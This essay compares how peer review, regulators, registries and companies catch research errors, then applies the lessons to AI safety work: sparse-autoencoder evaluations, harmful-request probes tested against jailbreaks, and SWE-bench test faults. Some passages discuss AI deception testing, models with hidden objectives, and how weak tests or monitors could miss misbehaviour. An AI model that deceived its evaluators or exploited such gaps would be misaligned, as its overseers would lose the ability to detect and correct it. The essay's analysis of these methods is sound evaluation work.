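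The Laura and John Arnold Foundation and the Center for Open Science supported the 2015 project, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded SCORE, according to Saunders in *Half the Building Is Still Standing*. Few researchers would have spent years on replications to advance their careers. *Registered Reports*, an article advocating that publishing format, points out that editors and reviewers often recommended against publishing such work.

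### What carries over to AI safety

The critics who compared research on scheming AI to the ape-language studies could equally have compared it to psychology experiments with flexible analysis. Someone testing a model for deception can choose among prompts, models, scoring rules and cut-offs after reading the answers, and each choice raises the false-positive rate, as it does in an experiment on students. Reviewers who share the author's methods are also likely to find those choices normal, as Bem's reviewers did.

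A psychologist usually wants to find an effect, but a company that tests its own model before release may be happy to find no misbehaviour. The easiest way to find none is to run a weak test. If a model misbehaves in 1% of conversations, a tester who runs 100 of them has a 37% chance of seeing no misbehaviour. With 300 conversations, the chance is about 5%. Rules on the size and strength of the test therefore matter more for such safety claims than they did for Bem.

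AI researchers have a large advantage over psychologists because they can often rerun a computer experiment cheaply and without recruiting anyone. That should settle many of the arguments about whether the second group of participants differed from the first. But they need access to the same model, and a company can keep its model and test questions to itself. Bem, by contrast, offered free replication packages and said he had received hundreds of requests for his materials.

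Preregistration is also less convincing when experiments are quick to run, because a researcher can run the study in an afternoon and register the plan the next morning. Psychologists who work with existing data have a similar problem. Simmons and his colleagues advise them to show that the result holds under many equally valid analyses. AI researchers could follow this advice more easily than most psychologists by running every reasonable combination of prompt and scoring rule and publishing the full range of results.

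## Clinical trials: what regulators, funders and drug companies caught

Medicine relies on peer review as heavily as psychology does, and medical researchers can also measure a dozen outcomes and report only the best one. But psychologists mostly had to check each other's work, while medical researchers answer to outsiders with money or patients at stake. A regulator can refuse to let a company sell a drug, a government institute can set conditions on the trials it pays for, and a drug company can drop a project if its own scientists can't repeat the discovery behind it.

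Much of the evidence comes from clinical trials, which test treatments on patients. Researchers usually assign patients at random to the treatment or to a comparison such as a placebo, so that any other differences between the groups are due to chance.

### Nine planted errors

The *BMJ*, a general medical journal, tested its own reviewers by sending them papers with deliberate errors (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004, *Effects of training on quality of peer review*). The researchers took three published reports of randomised trials, disguised their origins, and added nine major and five minor errors to each. About half of the 1,256 reviewers they considered agreed to take part. These reviewers knew that the papers were part of a study, but they got the journal's standard guidance and three weeks for each review.

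In *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), reviewers missed most of the errors in three papers. On average, they found 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. They most often caught biased randomisation, meaning that the trial didn't assign people to its groups fairly. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection spotted it, compared with less than 40% of the others.

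Journals use several reviewers, which helps. If each reviewer has a 29% chance of catching any given error (2.58 out of nine) and they miss errors independently, three reviewers will together catch about 64% (1 − 0.71³), or between five and six of the nine. The real figure would be lower because some errors are harder to see, so all three reviewers will tend to miss the same ones.

Most reviewers still reached the right verdict, and even among those with no training, 76% recommended rejecting the second paper. Some may have stopped looking once they had found enough to reject it, so the averages probably understate how many errors they could have found. But a reviewer can easily reject a paper with nine major errors for the wrong reasons, or after finding only some of the errors. A reviewer's chance of finding an error matters much more when a paper looks sound and has only one serious error.

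The *BMJ* also tried training its reviewers, randomly assigning them to a one-day workshop, exercises to do at home, or no training. On the next paper, two to three months later, the workshop group found an average of 2.96 major errors, the home-study group 3.14, and the untrained group 2.13. About six months later, the trained groups were still slightly ahead, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for how well reviewers had done at the start. More than 80% of those who took the training had expected it to improve their reviews.

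A later Cochrane review, *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, covers ten trials published up to April 2022 and concludes that training may do little or nothing for the quality of reviews. In its only result on catching errors, reviewers caught an average of 3.25 out of nine with training and 2.7 without. Those numbers match the last round of the *BMJ* experiment, so they are probably the same data and shouldn't count as a second confirmation.

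Reviewers may also look harder at results they find disappointing. Emerson and colleagues sent out two versions of an invented paper, identical except that one reported a benefit and the other reported no effect. Reviewers found more errors in the no-effect version and scored the identical methods section higher in the positive one.

According to *Keep calm and carry on*, Drummond Rennie, a deputy editor of the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, has said that if peer review were a drug, it would never get onto the market. Drugs need approval from a regulator, and regulators see much more than a manuscript.

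### What the FDA had on file

A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial it plans to use in its application. Before each trial, it must specify the primary outcome, which will decide whether the trial succeeded, and how it will analyse the data. Afterwards, the company reports the result using that method and gives the raw data to the FDA, whose statisticians run their own analyses. If the drug fails on the primary outcome and the company emphasises another measure on which it did well, the FDA can see the switch.

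Journal readers had no such protection. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared FDA reviews with journal articles for 12 antidepressants that the FDA approved between 1987 and 2004. Erick Turner, the lead author, had reviewed drugs for the FDA. His team used paper copies of the reviews for the eight older drugs, which colleagues had obtained through freedom of information requests, and found the reviews for the four newer ones on the FDA's website. The reviews covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. The team searched for a journal article on each trial and wrote to the manufacturer if they found none.

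| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as positive despite the verdict | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

The FDA judged 38 of 74 trials positive, or 51%. A doctor who read all 51 published trials would have counted 48 as positive, or 94%, including 37 that the FDA also judged positive and 11 that it did not. Another 22 trials with disappointing results were never published, so missing trials made up about two thirds of the 33 that were either unpublished or presented as successes. Of the 11 articles that presented disappointing trials as successes, nine left out the failed primary outcome and two gave it less prominence than a better result.

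Missing and repackaged trials made the drugs look more effective than they were. Turner and colleagues measured each drug's advantage over placebo in standard deviations, so that they could combine trials that used different scales. The average advantage was 0.41 in the journals, about a third higher than the 0.31 in the FDA's data. All 12 drugs still beat placebo when the team pooled the FDA's trials.

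The team could not tell whether companies never submitted the bad results or editors turned them down. The count of missing trials is probably a little high, because the team ignored articles that covered several trials at once.

In its approval decisions, the FDA caught what the journals missed. But it had no duty to correct the journals, and doctors prescribed from what they read there. The FDA approved fluoxetine (Prozac), the oldest drug in the set, in December 1987, and Turner's comparison came out in January 2008. For up to twenty years, the FDA had an accurate account of these trials while the medical literature had a flattering one, until a team outside the agency, led by one of its former drug reviewers, compared the two.

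### Heart trials before and after registration

A public registry gives readers a small part of the information the FDA gets. Researchers enter a trial's purpose, design and primary outcome in a database that anyone can search. Readers can then notice if the results are never published, or if the published article emphasizes a different outcome.

The most striking evidence that this matters comes from the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government funder. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers the institute's large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, collected with its full cooperation. It includes only trials with direct costs over $500,000 a year, because researchers nearly always publish trials that expensive, whatever the result. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17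 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. None of the earlier trials had been registered on the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov before publication, while all of the later ones had.

A fall that large is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0005). Kaplan and Irvin also considered other explanations. The share of trials using placebos had barely changed, from 60% to 64%, so a switch to comparing drugs with good existing treatments probably doesn't explain the fall. Industry had helped to pay for 23 of the 25 later trials or supplied the drugs, which should have worked against a fall. Nearly all the trials tested treatments that researchers had already studied, which counts against the possibility that drug companies had run out of good ideas.

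Their best evidence for registration comes from outcomes other than the primary one. In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment had a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If the investigators had been free to choose their main result afterwards, they could have claimed success in 12 of the 25 trials, or in 14 if the two real successes were not already among the 12. That is 48% to 56%, almost the same as before 2000. Investigators before 2000 did have some of this freedom, since seven of the 30 early articles didn't specify which outcome was primary.

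Registration may not deserve all the credit, because other things changed at the same time. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, leaving less room for a new treatment to help. The NHLBI had also become more involved in running its trials. Investigators had initiated most of the early trials, while nearly 80% of the later ones were cooperative agreements in which the institute took a direct part. Since all of the later trials were registered and none of the early ones were, no statistical adjustment can separate the effect of registration from the effects of these changes. Kaplan and Irvin say that their design doesn't allow them to infer a cause.

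The dates in their tables give another reason for caution. ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, but 18 of the 25 "preregistered" trials had received their first funding before then, and two of the 25 came out that year. Investigators registered these trials before publishing them but after starting them. Registering partway through can still constrain investigators who haven't seen the results, but it is a weaker commitment than "preregistered" suggests. For many of these trials, the funder's protocols and supervision may have constrained investigators as much as the registry did.

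### Making registration stick

Congress created the registry in a 1997 law, but researchers were slow to use it until journal editors intervened. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that advance registration would be a condition of publication. The following year, registrations rose by 73% in five months, according to Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*.

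Researchers wanted to publish in the editors' journals, so the editors made registration a condition of publication. A company needs a good journal to tell doctors about a successful trial, and since nobody knows at the start whether a trial will succeed, the safe course is to register it. But if the trial fails and the company would rather keep the results quiet, the editors can no longer pressure it by threatening not to publish them.

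Closing that gap required a law, the FDA Amendments Act, which Congress passed in 2007. It made public registration compulsory for many trials and ordered the government to add a results database to ClinicalTrials.gov. Under the act, the government can fine a sponsor (the company or institution responsible for a trial) for failing to post its results, whether or not a journal would publish them.

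The 2022 team repeated the FDA comparison for four newer antidepressants, approved between 2008 and 2013, to see whether publication had become more honest. The files covered 30 trials and 13,747 patients. The FDA judged 15 of the trials positive, and all 15 were published. Companies published seven of the other 15 accurately (47%), up from 11% for the older drugs. The journals overstated the average benefit by 0.05 standard deviations, down from 0.10.

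Of the other eight disappointing trials, six had not been published. The remaining two had each failed, but the company combined them in a single article and changed how it handled patients who dropped out, which produced a significant result. Readers learned only on the fifth page of the results that neither trial had succeeded alone. All eight cases involved just two of the four drugs. For the two newest drugs, both approved in 2013, the results in the journals matched the FDA's.

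The team's list of 30 trials suggests that registration mattered. All 22 trials with a registry number were published in some form, including the misleading pair, compared with only two of the eight without one. The pattern is encouraging, but the evidence is limited. Five of the six unpublished trials tested the same drug, vilazodone, and may have gone unpublished because of a single company's decision. The registered trials also tended to be more recent, so a general change in attitudes could have produced the same pattern.

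Turner and colleagues make the same point about their results as a whole. The antidepressant makers had faced years of lawsuits and bad publicity, and they might have improved their reporting without any new rules.

Sponsors complied poorly with the 2007 law for a long time. By January 2022, when the new comparison appeared, the government had left more than $5 billion in potential fines uncollected. The team attributed this to a lack of political will. They also cited a study of depression trials in which proper registration and reporting had become more common but were still very rare several years after becoming mandatory. Many journals that officially required advance registration kept publishing trials that were registered late or not at all.

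So the editors often failed to use a penalty they could have imposed without losing anything themselves, and the government hardly used its much heavier one. The antidepressant literature improved anyway, which suggests that a rule can change behaviour somewhat by making violations visible. But when nobody collects the fines, companies have the most to gain from breaking the rule on the trials they most want to hide. Turner and colleagues would prefer journals to use registered reports, though the major medical journals have been slow to adopt them.

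### Drug companies repeat the experiments

Before anyone tests a new drug on patients, researchers study the disease in cells and animals. Much of this preclinical work happens at universities. If an academic team reports that blocking some protein stops tumours from growing, a company may look for a drug that blocks it. Developing one can cost hundreds of millions of euros, so companies often repeat the key experiments first.

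In 2011, scientists at the German company Bayer reported how often its laboratories' results matched published findings. They had surveyed the heads of its laboratories on 67 projects from the previous four years, 47 of them on cancer. The published findings fully matched Bayer's own results in only 20–25% of the projects. In almost two thirds, the results conflicted badly enough to delay the project or, more often, end it. Marginal Revolution's *How good is published academic research?* (2011) quotes news coverage that compared this with what the venture capitalist Bruce Booth described as an unspoken rule in the industry that at least half of academic studies can't be repeated in an industrial laboratory.

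Bayer did not seem to have more success when it copied the published procedure exactly, although one would expect using different cells or a different test to cause some failures. It also mattered little whether the original paper had appeared in a prestigious journal or whether several independent groups had published on the same target. That last result is worrying because scientists usually consider a finding settled when three groups agree.

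A year later, the American company Amgen reported even worse results. Over about a decade, its cancer and blood-disease researchers had tried to confirm the findings of 53 "landmark" papers before building on them, and had succeeded with six (11%). They had deliberately picked papers that described something completely new, which are more likely to be wrong than papers that extend known results. The 11% figure is therefore a poor estimate for cancer research as a whole, but it is more relevant to a company deciding whether to build on an exciting new paper.

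Readers had to take much of what both companies reported on trust. Bayer's report was a short letter based on a questionnaire, and news coverage noted that the analysis had not been peer reviewed. Critics objected that the companies left most of their data unpublished. Readers could not learn which of the 53 landmark findings had failed or check whether Amgen had run the experiments properly. Bayer's scientists admitted that other laboratories might be unable to reproduce Bayer's own results, and said they were not claiming that the original authors were wrong.

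The companies also had their own interests. In *How to Identify the Papers Where the Data Just Won't Stand Up* (2014), a set of slides for a White House advisory council, C. Glenn Begley, who led the Amgen work, disclosed that he still held Amgen stock and worked for another drug company. It is hard to see how Amgen would profit from failing to confirm a promising cancer target, because it had good reason to want the findings to be true. But a company in a hurry might give up on a difficult experiment that a patient academic could get to work.

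If Bayer wrongly abandoned a target, the mistake would be almost invisible, because no one would develop the drug and no failed trial would reveal the error. Kane and Kimmelman, discussing the two reports, point out that nobody knows how often preclinical research leads people to drop a treatment that works, or whether losing one is worse than pursuing a false lead.

Still, these checks took far more work than any journal asks of its reviewers. A single Bayer replication sometimes took the equivalent of three or four full-time staff for six to twelve months. Companies paid for this because they would otherwise have risked much more on a finding that might not hold.

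What the companies learned mostly stayed private. As far as Bayer's scientists knew, no journal had retracted any of the studies behind their projects, and nobody had suspected those studies of being flawed. Another company could read the same paper the next year and spend another six months finding out that it couldn't reproduce the results.

### Data, leverage and independence

The FDA's statisticians were in a stronger position than the *BMJ*'s reviewers. They worked from the raw data and a plan written before the trial, so they could find errors that didn't show in the manuscript. They could refuse the company something it badly wanted, and they didn't need its approval for their conclusions. A journal reviewer usually has only that independence, and authors can take a rejected paper to another journal without fixing it.

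The other checkers had only some of these advantages. Journal editors could refuse publication, but a registry entry listed a team's plans, not its results. Bayer and Amgen produced their own data and could withhold investment. This protected their budgets but put little pressure on an academic who had already published the paper and had never asked the company for anything. The drug companies probably did the most thorough checking of all these outsiders, but they made the fewest public corrections.

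Access to the data also did little for readers until someone published the comparison. Turner's team could do that because it obtained the FDA's reviews through freedom of information law and the agency's website. It didn't need permission from the manufacturers, which had reason to prefer the version in the journals.

METR was in nearly the opposite position to the FDA when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. It saw the model's raw reasoning, but it could not block the release and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. To give an AI assessor the FDA's powers, an audit law would have to guarantee access to such data, the power to block a release and the right to publish without the company's approval, and someone would have to enforce it.

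## Sparse autoencoders: a safety method tested against simpler ones

In 2025 a team at Google DeepMind tested whether the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a very popular tool in mechanistic interpretability, was useful for anything, much as Bayer and Amgen had tested academic discoveries. The team had put a lot of work into SAEs. Academics at Bristol, Stanford and MIT were testing them too, and in most of the comparisons a much simpler technique did as well or better.

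### How the method works

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, with one number for each artificial neuron in a layer. These numbers are hard to interpret neuron by neuron because a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. In a small model that Anthropic studied, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) suspected in *Towards Monosemanticity* that the model gave each concept its own combination of neurons because it had more concepts to represent than neurons.

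A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that tries to recover those combinations. Its encoder turns the model's internal activity **x** into strengths *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on, one for each "feature" in a large dictionary. The strengths can't be negative, and most should be zero. Its decoder then tries to rebuild the activity from the active features:

**x̂** = **b** + *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + …

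Here **d**ᵢ is the pattern of neuron activity that belongs to feature *i*, and **b** is a constant. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained their autoencoders to minimise this loss, averaged over many pieces of text:

‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + *λ* Σ *f*ᵢ‖**d**ᵢ‖

The squared difference penalises a bad copy. The sum, weighted by *λ*, penalises every active feature in proportion to its strength. Without the factor ‖**d**ᵢ‖, the length of the pattern, the network could reduce this penalty by pairing tiny strengths with huge patterns.

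Suppose a layer has two neurons and the model uses three concepts. Korean text produces the activity (1, 0), a web request (0, 1) and an academic citation (0.6, 0.8). The first neuron therefore responds to both Korean and citations. An autoencoder with all three patterns in its dictionary can rebuild (0.6, 0.8) perfectly either as one unit of "citation" or as 0.6 of "Korean" plus 0.8 of "web request". The penalty is *λ* for the single feature and 1.4*λ* for the mixture, so training favours "citation".

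That is the right answer as long as Korean text and web requests rarely occur together. If a text contained 0.6 of one and 0.8 of the other, the autoencoder would falsely detect a citation, and the copy would still be perfect. Nobody has a list of a real language model's true concepts to check the answer against.

### How the early results came out

Hoagy Cunningham, Robert Huben and three co-authors posted *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* in September 2023. Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* on 4 October, having broken a 512-neuron layer into as many as 131,072 features. In May 2024 it applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model it was then selling. The largest autoencoder had 34 million features, including ones for the Golden Gate Bridge, insecure code and deception.

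Anthropic published both papers on its own research site, so no journal or conference had to accept them first. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) submitted theirs to ICLR, which accepted it after peer review. They had also shown drafts to others in the field. In their acknowledgements, they thank Adam Jermyn, who co-authored Anthropic's paper a few weeks later, and Leo Gao, who later led OpenAI's paper on the method. These readers knew the subject well, but they were also counting on the same idea to work.

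Anthropic's researchers acknowledged that it was hard to tell whether an autoencoder worked. Bricken and colleagues looked for a simple measure but had "yet to find anything satisfactory". Templeton and colleagues reported that about 65% of the features in their largest dictionary never became active in a sample of ten million tokens (words or pieces of words). They also warned against reading too much into a deception feature, since a model can represent the concept of lying without lying. They chose their first four examples for being easy to interpret, and used another Anthropic model, Claude 3 Opus, to grade how well the descriptions fitted.

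The publicity was less careful. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), the announcement on its company page, Anthropic promised "a path to breaking down complex neural networks into parts we can understand". In a blog post also titled *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Simon Willison wrote that Anthropic had extracted "millions of understandable features".

Researchers then worked on better autoencoders, and by December 2024 the field had eight designs. They often judged a design by how accurately it rebuilt the activity with a given number of active features. This accuracy is easy to measure, but as the toy example shows, it doesn't prove that the features are right.

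### Explaining a network that has learned nothing

To check the features themselves, researchers had a language model read passages in which a feature was active and write an explanation of the feature. A model then used the explanation to predict where else the feature was active, and the feature got a high score if the predictions were accurate.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on networks that had learned nothing. To make these networks, they took Pythia models, an open family with 70 million to about 7 billion parameters, and replaced the trained weights with random numbers. They then had a Llama model with 70 billion parameters explain and score 100 features sampled from each autoencoder.

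In many settings, especially in the larger models, the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones. Scores fell to around chance when Heap and colleagues replaced every word with fresh random noise, so the scoring itself was working.

A likely explanation is that a given word always enters the network as the same numbers, and random weights scramble these without erasing them. A feature that is active only on the word "bridge" is easy to explain. The features of random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens, while those of trained networks became less tied to particular words in later layers. So the autoencoders were finding something extra in the trained models, but the standard score couldn't detect it. The paper's first version was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The new title identifies the metrics as the problem, which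 fits the evidence better.

Anthropic had run this control in 2023 on its one-layer model, and the trained network scored clearly better. Heap and colleagues also saw a gap in their smallest models, but it narrowed as the models grew. So the 2023 control was sound but a poor guide to the large models people cared about.

### Averages, word counts and plain requests

Also in January 2025, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared autoencoders with simpler methods at detecting whether a text expresses a concept and at steering, which means changing a model's internal activity so that it writes about the concept. It tested Gemma Scope, a set of autoencoders that Google DeepMind had released for its open Gemma models, on 500 concepts at each of four places in two models. The concepts came from Gemma Scope's own feature list, which should have given the autoencoders an advantage.

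The simplest alternative is difference-in-means. For each concept, Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to help produce 144 short examples, half of which expressed the concept. They averaged the studied model's activity over each half and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction that can be used to detect the concept in new texts or added to the model's activity to steer it.

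For detection, the score is the chance that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. For steering, a language model gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is their harmonic mean, which is zero if any grade is zero.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (asking in words) | 0.929 | 0.894 |
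| ReFT-r1, the new method in *AxBench* | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen with the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The score of 0.695 is low partly because of the feature labels, which came from an automated system. When Wu and colleagues ignored those labels and used labelled examples to choose the best feature, detection rose to 0.917. But a main attraction of autoencoders is that they don't need labelled examples, and using them only brings autoencoders level with counting words. The good result for word counts also suggests that the vocabulary in GPT-4o-mini's texts made the concepts easy to detect, so the test is weak evidence about subtler concepts.

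Better-chosen features didn't help with steering. Prompting scored more than five times as high as the autoencoders. But most other ways of altering a model's internal activity also did badly, so the poor result isn't specific to autoencoders.

### A hundred datasets, and one earlier claim

A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline made the front page. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 such questions and trained probes on both autoencoder features and the raw activity. They thought features might help when data were scarce or unreliable, because a probe that uses a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

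The experiment tested what an engineer would gain from having autoencoders available. She would try five ordinary methods on each dataset, pick the best one using validation data, and measure it on fresh test data. She would then repeat this with autoencoder probes among her options. If the probes are useful, her test scores should rise. Because she chooses before seeing the test results, she can't pick an autoencoder probe just because it got lucky on the test data.

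With plenty of clean data, she would have picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and her average score would have dropped slightly. Autoencoder probes had no advantage on small or lopsided datasets either. In a direct comparison on data with wrong labels, they did no better than an ordinary probe.

They also did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. One feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with a score of 0.99, but its score fell to 0.64 in French translation.

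In October 2024, Anthropic reported that autoencoder probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones. Kantamneni and colleagues give two possible reasons why they found otherwise: Anthropic used a single dataset, and its baseline may have been weak. When both kinds of probe used only the last token of each text, autoencoder probes won on 2.2% of datasets. That rose to 19.6% when only the autoencoder probes could use the whole text, and fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes also had a good way of using it. Anthropic's baseline did use the whole text, but with a method that works poorly on raw activity.

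The researchers had earlier been misled in the same way. A previous forum post of theirs was more favourable to SAEs, but in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* (2025) they wrote that promising results kept disappearing once they found a strong baseline, and that they "really wanted SAEs to win". Their negative result is more believable because they hoped for the opposite and had looked hard for evidence against it. Kantamneni and colleagues later published the study at ICML, after peer review.

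They also tested all eight autoencoder designs from 2023 and 2024. Newer designs seemed slightly better for probing, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. More than a year of design improvements had made little or no noticeable difference for people using probes.

### DeepMind tries to use it

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published informal research notes that they didn't think suited a paper. They had chosen a task that a company might need, detecting users who want help with something harmful. Some of the harmful requests in their data came with jailbreaks, tricks for getting a model to comply. Some of the harmless ones looked harmful, such as a request for the word count of a dangerous-sounding text. The team trained its detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 others, which included jailbreaks that weren't in the training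 data.

An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. A single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did noticeably worse on the unfamiliar jailbreaks, the opposite of what the team had expected. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also got worse when it used the autoencoder's copy of the activity instead of the original, which suggests that the copy had lost relevant information.

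Smith and colleagues said this result alone would not have changed their plans. They also considered the AxBench and probing studies, a failed attempt by Farrell and others to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, and known defects in the features. They argued that if autoencoders were a big step forward, it should not have been so hard to find a convincing use for them. They decided to lower the priority of basic research on autoencoders for now, and suggested that the field had over-invested in them. But they kept the method as a tool, partly because it had helped them find accidental formatting differences between their harmful and harmless examples.

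The probing study and DeepMind's notes are not fully independent, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda helped write both. The Bristol and Stanford papers share no authors with either work, although the Stanford group thanked Nanda for advice on choosing features.

### Did they test the wrong thing?

In the discussion of DeepMind's notes, Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that even a perfect autoencoder could have failed this test. If every feature matched a real concept, a probe limited to a few of them still might not handle new jailbreaks any better. He thought the experiment was more informative about the limits of interpretability in general than about autoencoders. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a small gap would have been fine, but such a large one meant that the autoencoders had missed the concept or that the model had no single concept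 of harmful intent.

Another reader took up the second possibility, that the model might represent harm a little differently from how the benchmark defines it. A good autoencoder would then find the model's version. He suggested testing whether features could predict the model's behavior, such as whether it would refuse a request. That seems a fairer test of whether a method reveals how a model works, though it wouldn't help a company that needs to catch harmful requests as people define them.

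*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) offers a broader defence. The negative tests all started with a concept someone had already chosen. A probe needs labelled examples, so it can't find a concept nobody has thought to label. An autoencoder might find one, such as an unsuspected bias in a model or an unknown predictor of patients' health.

This is a real difference, but discovery methods need baselines too. Kantamneni and colleagues used an autoencoder feature to find that the AI-written texts in one dataset tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. They later found the same flaw with an ordinary classifier, but they knew what they were looking for, so it isn't clear that they would have noticed it without the autoencoder. A fair comparison would give each method to a team that doesn't know the answer.

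Marks conceded that simpler methods had done well in two of his own projects. In an exercise he ran with colleagues, teams tried to uncover a model's hidden objective, and searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to autoencoders. In an earlier project, he had used autoencoder features to remove gender bias from a classifier that guesses people's occupations, but deleting gendered words also worked well. He still thought features could help when nobody can collect data that separate the unwanted concept from the wanted one. A DeepMind researcher doubted that such cases would be common if people put as much effort into the data as into interpretability.

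Results from 2026 are mixed. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which appeared at ICML, tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, even though their reconstructions captured about 71% of the variation in the data. The method may work better on real language models, but the result is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to use autoencoders for a safety guarantee. Researchers can still use a tool that misses most features to find ideas worth checking, but a company can't search the features an autoencoder has found for deception, find nothing, and conclude that its model isn't deceptive.

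*Steering LLMs?* (2026), however, claims that autoencoders can beat simple baselines at AxBench's steering task. Its experiments use labels from Stack Exchange forums, which is relevant because Wu and colleagues had partly blamed shallow labels for the autoencoders' poor results. The importance of the claim depends heavily on which baseline the autoencoders beat, since difference-in-means scored 0.239 in the original test and prompting scored 0.894.

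For now, the best-supported use of sparse autoencoders is generating hypotheses that researchers then check by other methods. Marks and a DeepMind researcher agreed that autoencoders are more like clustering, a general way of sorting data into groups, than a way to find the model's true concepts. Marks added that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts probably had to change their minds.

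### Sixteen months

The first preprint appeared in September 2023. Heap's and Wu's papers came out about 16 months later, in January 2025, and DeepMind announced its decision 18 months after the preprint. Kantamneni and colleagues knew of only two negative results from before their own study, both from 2024.

The AxBench team could hardly have started much earlier, because DeepMind released Gemma Scope only in the summer of 2024. Researchers could have run the random-network test sooner, since the Pythia models were public in 2023. None of these tests used Claude 3 Sonnet, the source of the method's most famous results. Anthropic kept that model closed, so outsiders could not test those results.

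Most of the people who corrected the field had ties to it. The probing study came out of the MATS programme, and DeepMind's team had itself designed and released autoencoders. Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, had supported one of the 2023 preprint's authors and later helped fund AxBench. These ties did not prevent harsh results. But only DeepMind moved its own researchers to other work in response, and nobody could require Anthropic to respond.

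In ordinary peer review, reviewers would probably not have demanded the decisive baselines much sooner. The early papers claimed that features were interpretable, not that they were better than a linear probe at catching harmful requests, so reviewers had no obvious reason to ask for that comparison. ICLR accepted the 2023 preprint, and enthusiasm for the method continued. Anthropic had already used the random-network control on a small model, so a reviewer of *Scaling Monosemanticity* could reasonably have insisted on it for a large one, which might have saved about eight months.

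A reviewer of Anthropic's probing claim might well have asked for more datasets and a stronger baseline. The public answer to the claim came four months later, in February 2025. NeurIPS also took four months to review its papers in 2021.

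## SWE-bench and FrontierMath: errors found by those who relied on the scores

Google DeepMind tested sparse autoencoders because it wanted to use them. AI companies have the same reason to check benchmarks. OpenAI uses benchmark results when it applies its Preparedness Framework, which sets out when a model is capable enough to need extra safeguards. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* warns that flawed tests can distort safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

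A faulty benchmark can make a model look weaker than it is by rejecting correct answers, and the company may then leave out a safeguard it needed. It can also make a model look stronger than it is, if the marking is lax or the model saw the answers in training. In 2026 three organisations found large errors in scores that they had published or told others to use.

### How SWE-bench marks an answer

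SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can fix problems in real software. Each task is based on a problem that someone reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects and a programmer later fixed. The model gets the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to write its own fix. Software then runs two sets of tests that the model never sees. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is gone. The second checks that everything else still works. The model's fix has to pass every test in both sets.

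Many of the original tasks were unfair, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers on each. It kept 500 and released them in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. AI companies soon began routinely reporting their scores on it when they launched new models.

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the cause was the models or the tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes its review of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. Of the 138 problems, 82 (59.4%) had a serious fault in the tests or the description.

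In 49 problems, the tests required details that the description never mentioned. One task called for a change to pylint, a tool that checks Python code, and the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`. A programmer who solved the problem but gave the function another name would fail. In another 26, the tests checked for features beyond those described. One task in the mathematics library SymPy described one bug, but its tests came from a fix for three. The other seven problems had miscellaneous faults.

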